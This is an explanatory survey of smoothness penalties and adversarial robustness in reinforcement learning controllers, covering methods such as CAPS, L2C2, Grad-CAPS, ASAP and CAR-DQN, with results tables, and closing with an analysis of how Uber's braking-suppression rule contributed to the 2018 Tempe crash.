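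Results on four standard simulated tasks were mixed. On a pendulum task, CAPS cut the jerkiness of controllers trained with the DDPG algorithm from 47.6 to 7.1, but their average reward fell from −146 to −188 because they reached the goal more slowly. On Ant, where a four-legged robot learns to walk, average reward rose by 12% to 25% with all four algorithms tested. These gains were smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, so they are weak evidence of a real improvement.

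### Why one constant can smooth too much

A global Lipschitz constant must be large enough for the steepest part of a policy. Suppose the state is a single number and the action must rise from 0 to 1 as the state changes by 0.1. The policy needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 10. A global limit of 2 would spread the rise over at least 0.5, making the action wrong across much of that range. A global limit of 10 would permit the rise but also let a sensor error of 0.02 shift the action by up to 0.2 anywhere else. With local limits, the constant could be 10 where the action must rise and 0.5 elsewhere, so the same error outside the steep region would shift the action by at most 0.01.

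Kobayashi (2022), in *L2C2*, argues that CAPS smooths too much because it acts like a global limit. Its random noise can reach distant states, and its temporal term links every action to the next, which in the extreme produces a policy that never changes its action. L2C2 (locally Lipschitz continuous constraint) instead aims for

distance between π(s₁) and π(s₂) ≤ K_U · distance between s₁ and s₂

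for all s₁ and s₂ in a neighborhood U of the current state, where each neighborhood has its own constant K_U.

The size of the neighborhood depends on how far the system moves in one step. If the state changes from s to s′, L2C2 picks a nearby state s̃ by shifting each coordinate of s by a random multiple, between −1 and 1, of that coordinate's change. It then penalizes the difference between the policies at s and s̃, with more weight when s̃ is close to s. L2C2 uses the same overall penalty strength everywhere because nobody can choose a suitable constant for every neighborhood in advance. Kobayashi expects the reward to outweigh the penalty wherever the task requires a large change in action.

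CAPS also applies a soft penalty around states that the controller visits, so the two methods are more alike than the words "global" and "local" suggest. But they gave very different results in Kobayashi's four simulated tasks with noisy observations. In Swingup, a controller swings a pendulum up and balances it. In Reacher, an arm reaches for a target, and in Hopper, a one-legged robot hops forward. "Change" is the average difference between successive actions.

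| Task | Reward, no penalty | Reward, CAPS | Reward, L2C2 | Change, no penalty | Change, CAPS | Change, L2C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swingup | 650 | 240 | 694 | 0.084 | 0.026 | 0.075 |
| Reacher | 14.7 | −1.6 | 15.4 | 0.132 | 0.003 | 0.096 |
| Hopper | 1,562 | 762 | 2,092 | 0.157 | 0.004 | 0.174 |
| Ant | 2,724 | 911 | 2,763 | 0.635 | 0.002 | 0.531 |

With CAPS, the controllers for the last three tasks hardly changed their actions. In Swingup, CAPS interfered with the switch from swinging the pendulum up to balancing it. However, Kobayashi used the settings from CAPS's published code instead of tuning them for each task, and acknowledges that better settings might avoid the problem. The results therefore show how much damage an excessive penalty can do, but they don't show that CAPS necessarily causes such damage.

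L2C2 preserved the reward partly by smoothing very little. It reduced the average change by 11% in Swingup and 16% in Ant, but increased it in Hopper. Four years later, Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) reported in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* that the original L2C2 gave almost no benefit from smoothing, however strong its penalty was.

### Penalizing zigzags instead of change

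Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that CAPS penalizes useful changes as heavily as jitter. If an action rises by 15 and then falls by 10, CAPS's temporal penalties add up to 25, the same as if the action had risen by 15 and then by another 10. The paper's method, Grad-CAPS, penalizes the difference between successive changes, which is 25 for the zigzag and 5 for the steady rise. It then scales this difference by the net movement over both steps. The simplest version divides by the net movement, which gives a penalty of 25/5 = 5 for the zigzag and 5/25 = 0.2 for the steady rise.

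Without this scaling, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every change in action. The scaling limits the penalty for a large jump that the controller does not reverse, and making the jump larger adds almost nothing to it.

Lee and colleagues tested two smoothness penalties, CAPS and Grad-CAPS, on a task with a target that jumps between two levels. The average reward was −14.3 both with no penalty and with Grad-CAPS, but −18.6 with CAPS, which rounded off the jumps. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, CAPS made successive actions 39% more alike but reduced the reward from 13,060 to 10,126. Grad-CAPS kept the reward at 13,092 but made successive actions only 10% more alike. On Humanoid, a simulated human figure, Grad-CAPS was nearly as smooth as CAPS, and its reward was 8,014, compared with 7,076 for CAPS and 7,530 for no penalty.

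### The 2026 revisions

*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) introduces ASAP, a method that treats states as similar if they could follow from the same previous state. CAPS and L2C2 instead compare a real state with an artificial one that might never occur. In ASAP, an extra output of the network learns to predict the next action from the previous state, and the penalty grows with the gap between that prediction and the actual action. ASAP also includes a temporal term based on Grad-CAPS.

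The table gives their results with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Walker is a simulated two-legged robot, and jerkiness is measured with the same frequency-based metric Mysore and colleagues used.

| Penalty | Hopper, reward | Hopper, jerkiness | Walker, reward | Walker, jerkiness | Ant, reward | Ant, jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,902 | 1.71 | 2,654 | 1.76 | 1,434 | 1.50 |
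| CAPS | 2,362 | 0.28 | 2,179 | 0.57 | 2,185 | 1.26 |
| L2C2 | 2,345 | 1.34 | 2,014 | 1.69 | 1,393 | 1.46 |
| Grad-CAPS | 2,737 | 0.19 | 1,967 | 0.34 | 2,419 | 1.12 |
| ASAP | 2,691 | 0.18 | 3,128 | 0.35 | 2,574 | 1.09 |

Every penalty lowered the average reward on Hopper, and all but L2C2 raised it on Ant. Kwak and Hwang suspect that ASAP smooths too much in the parts of Hopper that need rapid changes. The standard deviations of these rewards range from about 600 to 1,200, so many of the differences could be due to chance. With SAC, another algorithm, no penalty changed the average reward on Hopper or Walker by more than 5%, and ASAP reduced jerkiness by 42% and 30%, respectively. A smoother controller can also be more precise. In a detailed simulation of a robot arm, ASAP cut the average distance between the arm's tip and its target from 0.90 to 0.62 cm.

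Kobayashi and Yamanaka kept L2C2's neighborhoods but corrected three flaws in its penalty:

- The penalty gives more weight to pairs of states that are close together, but it measures closeness by the coordinate that moved most. With many coordinates, at least one almost always moves nearly as far as allowed, so most pairs receive close to the minimum weight. The new version rescales the distance.
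- The original measure of the difference between two policies levels off when they differ greatly, leaving training with almost no gradient where smoothing is most needed. The new measure has no upper limit.
- The original averages the penalty over all the sampled states, while a Lipschitz constant depends on the worst case. The new version gives more weight to the largest penalties.

The revised method, L2C2-v2, made controllers smoother on three tasks with each of two algorithms, and reward rose in every case except Hopper with one algorithm. But on Ant, which rewards speed, strengthening the penalty made the motion smoother and reduced the reward. The original method avoided this tradeoff because it barely smoothed the motion.

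Kobayashi and Yamanaka also trained a controller for a real four-legged robot. After full training, its tracking error was similar with and without the L2C2-v2 penalty, but with the penalty the robot's joints moved more smoothly and did less work. When the commanded velocity changed suddenly, the robot fell over without the penalty but kept walking with it.

### What a Lipschitz limit can cost

Requiring a policy to be smooth cannot raise the best achievable reward, because every policy that meets the requirement was already available without it. So when a smoothness penalty raises reward, it must do so by helping training find a better policy or by making the policy work better in conditions that training did not include.

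In Mysore and colleagues' target task, a policy that stays still at the target and has a Lipschitz constant of at most L can cover at most a share L of the remaining distance in each step. If L is 1 or more, the limit does no harm because it still allows the ideal policy, which reaches the target in one step. If L is 0.5, at least half the distance remains after each step, and the distances at all steps add up to at least twice what they would be under the ideal policy. But if the sensor has independent random errors, a flatter policy can be better even though it approaches the target more slowly, because halving the slope from 1 to 0.5 reduces the typical long-run distance from the target by 42%.

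Cho and Kim (2024), in *On the Stability of Lipschitz Continuous Control Problems*, prove a more general result about controllers that can change their actions only gradually over time. Their limit is

‖a(t₁) − a(t₂)‖ ≤ L · |t₁ − t₂|,

where a(t) is the action at time t. Let Q^L be the highest total reward achievable under this limit from a given state and starting action, with later rewards discounted. Raising the limit from L to L + ℓ changes this value by

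0 ≤ Q^(L+ℓ) − Q^L ≤ Cℓ/(L + ℓ),

where C is a constant that depends on the system and the reward but not on L. If L is already 100, raising it by 1 gains at most about C/100. As L grows without limit, the value approaches the best possible without any restriction.

The inequality assumes that the system and reward vary smoothly and that future rewards are discounted steeply. If nearby trajectories can separate at a rate of 1 per second, a reward one second away must count for less than 37% of an immediate one. The inequality also does not determine how large L must be to make the total loss small, because for large ℓ the right-hand side approaches C regardless of L. It does not cover a limit on how much the action varies between nearby states.

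### Imitating a smooth expert

In all these examples, smoothness reduces reward only if the task needs a steeper response than the limit or penalty allows. In imitation learning, a smooth controller can fail even when the behavior it copies is smooth. An expert demonstrates a task, and a learner fits a policy to the recorded states and actions. The simplest method, behavior cloning, treats this as an ordinary prediction problem. Small errors can then compound, because each one leads to a state slightly different from those in the demonstrations, where the next error may be larger.

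Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that these errors can grow exponentially even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable both under the expert's control and with no control at all. Stable here means that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. The theorem applies to imitators they call simple, which have no memory, an average action that varies smoothly with the state, and the same randomness, if any, in every state. Ordinary deterministic networks with smooth outputs qualify.

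Let ε be an error that a suitable learner can achieve on the expert's own states, and let H be the number of steps in the task. For some family of tasks, every learning method that produces a simple imitator has an expected cost, on at least one task in the family, of at least a constant times the smaller of

1.05^H · ε and 1/(ML²).

L limits the slope of the imitator's average action, and M limits how quickly that slope changes. 1.05^H is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200 steps. The bound stops growing at a level set by 1/(ML²), so the guaranteed harm is smaller for imitators that are allowed to be less smooth.

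### Two systems that look the same

The proof uses two systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. The state has two coordinates, p and q, and the controller adds u to the next p and v to the next q. With one choice of the numbers that the proof allows, the systems are:

| | Next p | Next q | Expert's u | Expert's v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.2p + 0.3q + u | −0.3p + 0.6q + v | −1.2p − 0.3q | 0.3p |
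| System B | −0.95p + 0.3q + u | 0.6q + v | 0.95p − 0.3q | 0 |

Both systems settle to zero if the controller does nothing, and each also settles to zero under its own expert. If p is zero in every demonstration, both experts choose u = −0.3q and v = 0, and q shrinks by 40% per step in both systems. The data therefore do not show which system the learner faces.

Near zero, a smooth imitator is approximately linear. To match the demonstrations, it must use u = ap − 0.3q, where a is its response to p, which the data do not determine. The term −0.3q cancels the influence of q on p, so each step multiplies p by 1.2 + a in system A and by a − 0.95 in system B. p shrinks toward zero only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2 in system A and between −0.05 and 1.95 in system B, so no value of a works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.125, makes p grow by 7.5% per step in either system, so an initial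 error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 100 steps.

The initial error comes from demonstrations that start elsewhere. In those, the expert's action brings p to exactly zero in one step, but it follows a complicated curve that the learner can only approximate. The learner misses slightly, and p begins to grow. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would not copy the expert.

The theorem requires that the learner not know which system it faces and not be able to try actions on it. If it knew the system, it could choose a response to p that works there, and trying a few actions would reveal the system. The theorem therefore does not apply to reinforcement learning with smoothness penalties, where the controller interacts with the system during training. The demonstrations must also be narrow. If they varied enough in every direction, they would show how the expert responds to p, and Simchowitz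 and colleagues prove that the errors of plain cloning would then grow at most in proportion to H.

An imitator can also avoid this particular problem by giving up any one of the restrictions that keep the imitator simple. In a simpler pair of systems, the next value of a single coordinate x is 1.1x + u in one system and −1.1x + u in the other. A controller that alternates between u = −1.1x and u = 1.1x brings x to zero within two steps in either system. A controller with memory can identify the system from a single step and then respond correctly. A memoryless controller can choose between the two responses at random, with a 50% chance of reaching zero at each step. It can even be deterministic if it switches between the two responses over ever narrower bands as x approaches zero, but it is then far from smooth.

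The expert has no abrupt decision to copy, so the harm comes from restricting the imitator's form. A smooth imitator with memory can avoid this failure, so smoothness alone does not cause it. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that if the systems may be unstable without control, errors can grow exponentially for every kind of imitator, however complex.

They also tested several imitators on the stable systems from their proof. Besides plain cloning, they tried diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually refining random noise, so the randomness can depend on the state. Some versions executed "chunks" of four or eight actions before observing the state again. The researchers measured how far the system drifted along a direction where the expert keeps it at zero.

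Plain cloning drifted rapidly, and its drift increased during training even as its prediction error on the expert's data fell. An engineer who checked only the prediction error would have thought the controller was improving. Diffusion policies drifted less. Adding chunks reduced the drift further, and it did not grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues attribute the benefit of chunks to the system's stability, which damps errors while the controller is not reacting to them. Random actions, which do not copy the expert, drifted less than any of the learned policies.

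## Is the best policy already robust to disturbed observations?

Smoothness penalties make a robot's motion less jerky and can also protect its controller from wrong sensor readings. Researchers in reinforcement learning disagree about whether this protection has to reduce performance. Some have shown that a policy can be the best under normal conditions but earn no reward once an attacker disturbs its observations. Others reply that the policy that is best under normal conditions is also the most robust one in nearly every state, much as Yang and colleagues argued for well-separated images.

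### An adversary that changes only the observation

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines a state-adversarial decision process. (Huan Zhang, the first author, is not the Hongyang Zhang who co-developed TRADES.) At each step the system is in a true state s, and an adversary picks an observation from a permitted set B(s), usually all states within a fixed radius of s. The controller acts on that observation, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state. For example, a car with a GPS error plans its turn from the wrong position and may hit a wall.

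The value of a policy in a given state is the expected total reward from there, with later rewards discounted. For a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's. Finding the policy that does best against its own worst adversary is harder, and Zhang and colleagues prove that in some tasks no such policy exists.

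The example has three states in a ring and two actions, "stay" and "move to the next state". Moving earns 1 in state 1, staying earns 1 in states 2 and 3, and everything else earns 0. Each reward counts 1% less than one received a step earlier, so earning 1 at every step gives a total of 100. The adversary can show the controller any of the three states.

| Policy | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 | Value from state 3 |
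|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary policy, no adversary | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Best ordinary policy, worst adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Choose at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The best ordinary policy moves in state 1 and stays in the other two. The adversary shows state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 otherwise, so this policy always takes the wrong action. The last three policies don't depend on the observed state, so the adversary cannot affect them.

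A best policy would have to do at least as well as every other policy from every state. To match the 100 that "always stay" earns from states 2 and 3, it must stay on every observation, because the adversary could present any of them. But then it earns nothing from state 1, where choosing at random earns 50.

The result depends on requiring one policy to be best from every state. An engineer who knows how often the system starts in each state can still rank policies by their average value. The result also depends on an adversary who can make a state look like one that needs a different action. The same problem arises when a radius crosses the true boundary.

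### Penalizing the largest change in action

Zhang and colleagues instead limit how much an adversary can take away. They prove that the loss of value is at most α times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that a permitted observation can cause, where

α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · (the largest possible reward)

and γ is the discount factor, 0.99 in the example. With rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, although no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if the adversary can shift the action probabilities by no more than about half a percentage point.

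The theorem still suggests a penalty. At each state the controller visits, the training procedure searches the permitted set for the observation that changes the action most, then penalizes that change. CAPS instead uses a random nearby state. Like the TRADES penalty, this one does not depend on whether the correct action changes, and a policy that ignores its observations incurs no penalty.

The table compares ordinary training with penalized training for three algorithms. One of them, DQN, learns how much reward each action leads to and takes the action that leads to the most. Freeway and BankHeist are Atari video games. "Attacked" is the lowest average reward under any of the attacks tried.

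| Task | Ordinary, undisturbed | Ordinary, attacked | Penalized, undisturbed | Penalized, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (PPO) | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |
| Walker (PPO) | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Ant (DDPG) | 1,487 | 142 | 2,186 | 2,007 |
| Hopper (DDPG) | 3,302 | 606 | 3,068 | 1,609 |
| Freeway (DQN) | 34.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| BankHeist (DQN) | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 |

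The penalty raised reward without disturbances by 26% on Humanoid and 47% on Ant, but lowered it by 12% on Freeway. Simply attacking the controller during training worked much worse. With attacks on half of the training steps, reward without disturbances on Humanoid fell to 234.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, suggest why such a penalty might improve ordinary performance. In many physical environments the state changes smoothly, which they argue favors policies that act similarly in similar states. A penalty on abrupt changes then steers training away from erratic policies. But the best policy may not be smooth even when the state changes smoothly, as the example of the car and the obstacle showed.

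### The argument that the best policy is already robust

In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that only a few exceptional states create a conflict. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The best action in s is the one with the highest Q*. Their consistency assumption is that, for every state s, all states within ε of s have the same best action as s.

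Under this assumption, an adversary can show the best policy a wrong state, but only one in which the same action is best. The policy therefore acts as it would without the adversary and earns the same reward. No policy can earn more under attack than the best policy earns undisturbed, so the best ordinary policy is also the most robust.

The reasoning is valid, but the assumption rarely holds exactly. If the state varies continuously, the assumption requires a single action to be best in every state, just as a globally robust classifier must give every input the same label. The assumption can hold if gaps separate the states that need different actions, which may be true of the screens in a video game.

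An extended version, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), instead lets the adversary show only nearby states that have the same best action as the true one. A best robust policy then always exists, but only because the definition excludes every observation that could mislead the best ordinary policy. How much this matters depends on how many states the exclusion affects.

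### How much space the exceptional states fill

Both papers prove that every exceptional state lies within ε of a tie, where two actions are equally good, or a jump, where Q* changes abruptly and the best action changes with it. Li and colleagues argue that ties and jumps are rare in complex tasks, so the exceptional states fill a volume of roughly ε^d, where d is the number of state variables. This volume is negligible when ε is small and d is large.

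The 2024 paper proves this figure only for tasks in which Q* is continuous and the number of ties is finite. Those conditions are very restrictive, because isolated points cannot divide a plane, or any higher-dimensional region, into separate parts, so one action must be best everywhere except at the ties. If Q* is continuous and two parts of the region need different actions, a whole line or surface of ties must lie between them. The volume near a surface shrinks in proportion to ε, which is much slower than ε^d.

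For example, suppose a road 4 m wide and 50 m long leads to an obstacle, and a car should pass on whichever side it is already on. Every point on the center line is then a tie. If ε is 0.1 m, the exceptional positions form a strip 0.2 m wide that covers 5% of the road. A single tie in the middle of the road would affect only a disk covering 0.016% of the road.

The assumption is more plausible in Li and colleagues' experiments, which use Atari games and a radius of 1/255. At that radius, an attacker can change each pixel by at most one step on the 256-level scale, which should rarely change the right move.

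### Why trained policies fail anyway

If the best policy is robust, it is puzzling that networks trained to find it collapse under attack. DQN trains a network Q so that

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. Training reduces the average difference between the two sides, called the Bellman error. Li and colleagues prove that a network can be very close to Q* on average and still be vulnerable almost everywhere.

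For example, suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the network chooses the wrong action only in 100 slivers, each 0.0001 wide and spaced 0.01 apart. It is wrong in 1% of states. But every state is within 0.005 of a sliver, so an adversary who can shift the observation by that much can always trigger a wrong action. If the network's error is small at every state, such slivers cannot appear where one action is clearly better. In the one-dimensional task that Li and colleagues use for their proof, the remaining vulnerable states lie in a band about 2ε wide around the point where the best action changes. Even a perfect network would be vulnerable there.

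They therefore try to minimize the largest error instead of the average. Their theory uses an operator that updates Q as follows:

new Q(s, a) = r + γ · E[ min Q(s′, the action that looks best at s̃) ],

where E is the average over possible next states and the minimum is over observations s̃ in B(s′). The adversary chooses what the controller sees, the controller picks the action that looks best for that observation, and the true state determines what the action is worth. Under the consistency assumption, this update leaves Q* unchanged. However, repeating it does not always converge.

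CAR-DQN, the simpler, practical method, finds the nearby observation for each recorded step at which the network's value is furthest from the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), and gives more weight to steps with large differences. The target comes from the undisturbed step, so CAR-DQN, like adversarial training, assumes that the right answer is the same for every permitted alteration.

| Game | Average error, undisturbed | Average error, attacked | Largest error, undisturbed | Largest error, attacked |
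|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,326 | 27 | 1,356 | 1,357 |
| RoadRunner | 43,795 | 0 | 49,500 | 48,230 |

Robustness came with almost no loss in performance in these games, as the theory predicts. The emphasis on the largest errors is probably not the main reason for the robustness. When Li and colleagues weighted all steps equally but still trained on the worst nearby observations, reward under attack in RoadRunner was 36,760, compared with zero after ordinary training.

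### What worst-case training does to simulated robots

In December 2025, members of the same group tested whether training can find the robust policy that their theory describes. In *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary PPO with PPO trained against the strongest adversary, and proposed BARPO as a remedy. The table gives undisturbed reward, followed by the lowest average reward under six attacks.

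| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Strongest adversary | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest adversary made the robots much more robust but cut undisturbed reward by 32% to 72%. Li and colleagues blame the training process for this loss, as Yang and colleagues did for images. Gradient training stops at any policy that no small adjustment can improve. The strongest adversary sharply lowers the score of every fragile policy, so low-scoring policies separate the robust ones. A robot that learns a robust but slow gait may be unable to reach a better one, because it would first have to pass through fragile gaits that score worse. In a toy task with two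 states, about a third of starting policies got stuck at a poor policy.

BARPO adds the ordinary training objective and uses a milder adversary, which picks the observation that most changes the policy's action probabilities instead of the one that most reduces reward. Adding the ordinary objective to training with the strongest adversary also restored most of the undisturbed reward, so the milder adversary mainly improves robustness. On Ant, it raised reward under the worst attack by 138% and lowered undisturbed reward by 6.8%. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 penalty also kept undisturbed reward within about 5% of ordinary PPO's, or above it, on all four robots. The large losses therefore come from one way of training, not from robustness in general.

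Even with BARPO, the worst attack removed 34% to 64% of the reward. Better training might eliminate this loss, but the theory may not apply to these robots. The proofs in the two earlier papers assume a finite set of actions, while the force on a joint can take any value in a range. The best force usually changes slightly whenever the state does, so neighboring states rarely have exactly the same best action. An adversary can therefore cause at least small errors in almost every state, and some of the loss may be unavoidable.

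### Natural changes and certified policies

For Pong, Zhang and colleagues proved that changing each pixel by at most 1/255 could not alter the controller's action on any frame of the games they ran. This guarantee covers only very small changes, and does not extend to brightening the whole screen by two steps on the 256-level scale.

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), Ezgi Korkmaz examined Atari policies trained to be robust, including some trained with Zhang and colleagues' method. According to Li and colleagues, these policies remained susceptible to changes that do not depend on the policy under attack. Such changes do not require an attacker who knows the network, so a shift in lighting or a badly mounted camera might cause them. The certificates do not cover these changes, so the result does not contradict the certificates.

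Enlarging the radius is not a good solution. If the picture in Pong moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels at the edge of the ball change by the full contrast between ball and background. An L∞ radius large enough to include this shift also lets an attacker erase the ball. A controller certified at that radius would have to act the same whether or not the ball was visible.

### Rare states in which a crash is decided

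The harm an adversary can do in the exceptional states depends on more than their volume. Near a tie, a single wrong action reduces the expected return only slightly if Q* is continuous, because the two actions are almost equally good. This supports Li and colleagues' view that the exceptions seldom matter. On RoadRunner, Zhang and colleagues could certify only 47.5% of their controller's actions, yet attacks did not reduce its reward, which also fits this view. But repeated errors can add up, as when chattering steers a car into an obstacle.

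Where the best policy switches abruptly between actions, one wrong action can cause a failure. Suppose a car moves 1 m per control step and needs 30 m to stop. It can wait another step if it is at least 31 m from an obstacle, but must brake at once if it is any closer. The best ordinary policy therefore brakes when its distance reading is below 31 m. If the reading can be wrong by up to 0.5 m, the error can change the car's action only between 30.5 m and 31.5 m from the obstacle, which is 1% of a 100 m road.

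Every car that approaches the obstacle must cross that stretch. If the car is between 30.5 m and 31 m away when it should brake, an adversary can show it a reading of 31 m or more. The car then continues for one more step and can no longer stop in time. With evenly spread starting positions, this happens on half of all approaches. A policy that brakes at readings below 31.5 m never crashes, and without an adversary it merely brakes one step early half the time. The most robust policy is therefore different from the policy that is best without an adversary, even though the exceptional states are rare.

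None of these studies weights the exceptional states by how much harm a wrong action there would do. Li and colleagues measure them by volume, while Zhang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues use penalties that weight states by how often the controller visits them. Total reward under attack does reflect crashes if the reward function penalizes them. CAR-DQN's emphasis on large errors could also direct training toward dangerous states, since a mistake about a disaster produces a large error. But in the Atari experiments Li and colleagues clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so a disaster could count no more than losing a point.

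A different group comes closer. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, guarantee a minimum for

(1/β) · log E[exp(βX)],

where X is the total reward of an episode and β is a negative number that sets how strongly bad outcomes count. Suppose one policy always earns 90, while another earns 100 but has a 1% chance of earning nothing. The second has the higher average, 99. With β at −0.1, however, it scores only 46, and the first still scores 90. The adversary also has a single budget for the whole episode, so it can save its largest disturbance for the moment when it does the most damage.

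In their experiments, training with some aversion to risk generally raised the guaranteed minimum, especially when the adversary's budget was large. Too much aversion lowered it again, because the policies became overly cautious. The measure penalizes bad episodes as a whole, so it does not identify the states where a wrong action would be dangerous.

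## What suppressing abrupt braking cost in the 2018 Uber crash

On March 18, 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's engineers had written a rule that delayed hard braking for one second, because they worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that weren't there. That second was most of the time left before impact when the car recognized the danger. The car had already lost more than four seconds by misjudging where Herzberg was going.

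### From detection to impact

The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. It was night, but streetlights lit the road. Herzberg was walking across the road outside a crosswalk, from the median toward the right-hand side. The radar first detected her about 350 feet (107 m) ahead.

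| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
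| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The wait ends; an alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The speed fell slightly before the emergency because the car was approaching a planned right turn.

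The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. Once a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane had kept its classification long enough to build up a short history, the system predicted that it would continue along that lane. None of these predictions had Herzberg crossing the road. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not included crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals.

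The car's classifier and its braking therefore made opposite errors. The classifier was too sensitive and kept changing its classification of the same person, while the braking was not sensitive enough and hardly responded when the right action changed from driving on to stopping. A steadier classifier would have helped, so the crash does not show that smoothness is bad in every part of a system.

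### One second of action suppression

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required either of two things:

- braking harder than 7 m/s², or 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity (0.71 g)
- changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, a rate that engineers call jerk.

In an emergency, the software began "action suppression". It withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this period began.

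If the danger remained after the wait, the software checked whether braking within the two limits would prevent the collision. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because the designers had not programmed it to brake hard merely to reduce the force of impact. The car therefore switched abruptly from strong to weak braking when a collision became just beyond what it could avoid within those limits.

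Uber told investigators that it had suppressed abrupt braking because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme maneuvers. The board's preliminary report, quoted by KQED, gave the aim as "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". As summarized in Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, that report said the system recognized the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact and that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control. The final report changed the time to 1.2 seconds and described the more complicated rule.

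Engineers wrote this rule by hand, and it governed the car's behavior over time. Nobody had trained the car to give the same output for similar inputs, so the crash is not evidence about how a network with learned local robustness would behave. The jerk limit is closer to the restriction that Cho and Kim studied, in which an action may change only gradually from one moment to the next. Still, the suppression involved the same tradeoff as an oversized radius, with fewer needless reactions but more missed ones. Waiting for confirmation, as in hysteresis, is safe only if the current action is acceptable in the meantime, and continuing to drive was not acceptable here.

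### How much the wait and the limits mattered

A rough calculation from the board's figures can separate the effects of the wait and the limits. When the car recognized the emergency, it was about 22 m from the point of impact and already slowing by about 1 m/s². Police found in tests that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. The last row of the table assumes that the brakes take 0.3 seconds to reach that level.

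| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate impact speed |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| No wait, same limits | 31 mph |
| No wait, jerk limit raised to 20 m/s³ | 22 mph |
| No wait, full braking at 0.92 g | 9 mph |

The last figure is the least certain, because an error of 0.05 seconds in the timing would change it by several miles per hour. Removing the wait alone would still have left a fast, dangerous impact. With braking increasing at 5 m/s³, the car would have needed almost all of the remaining 1.2 seconds to reach even the permitted 0.71 g. The limits on how hard and how suddenly the car could brake therefore mattered at least as much as the wait.

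Uber's system switched off Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its braking system for 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software detected the emergency. In 17 of the 20 variations, the car would have slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

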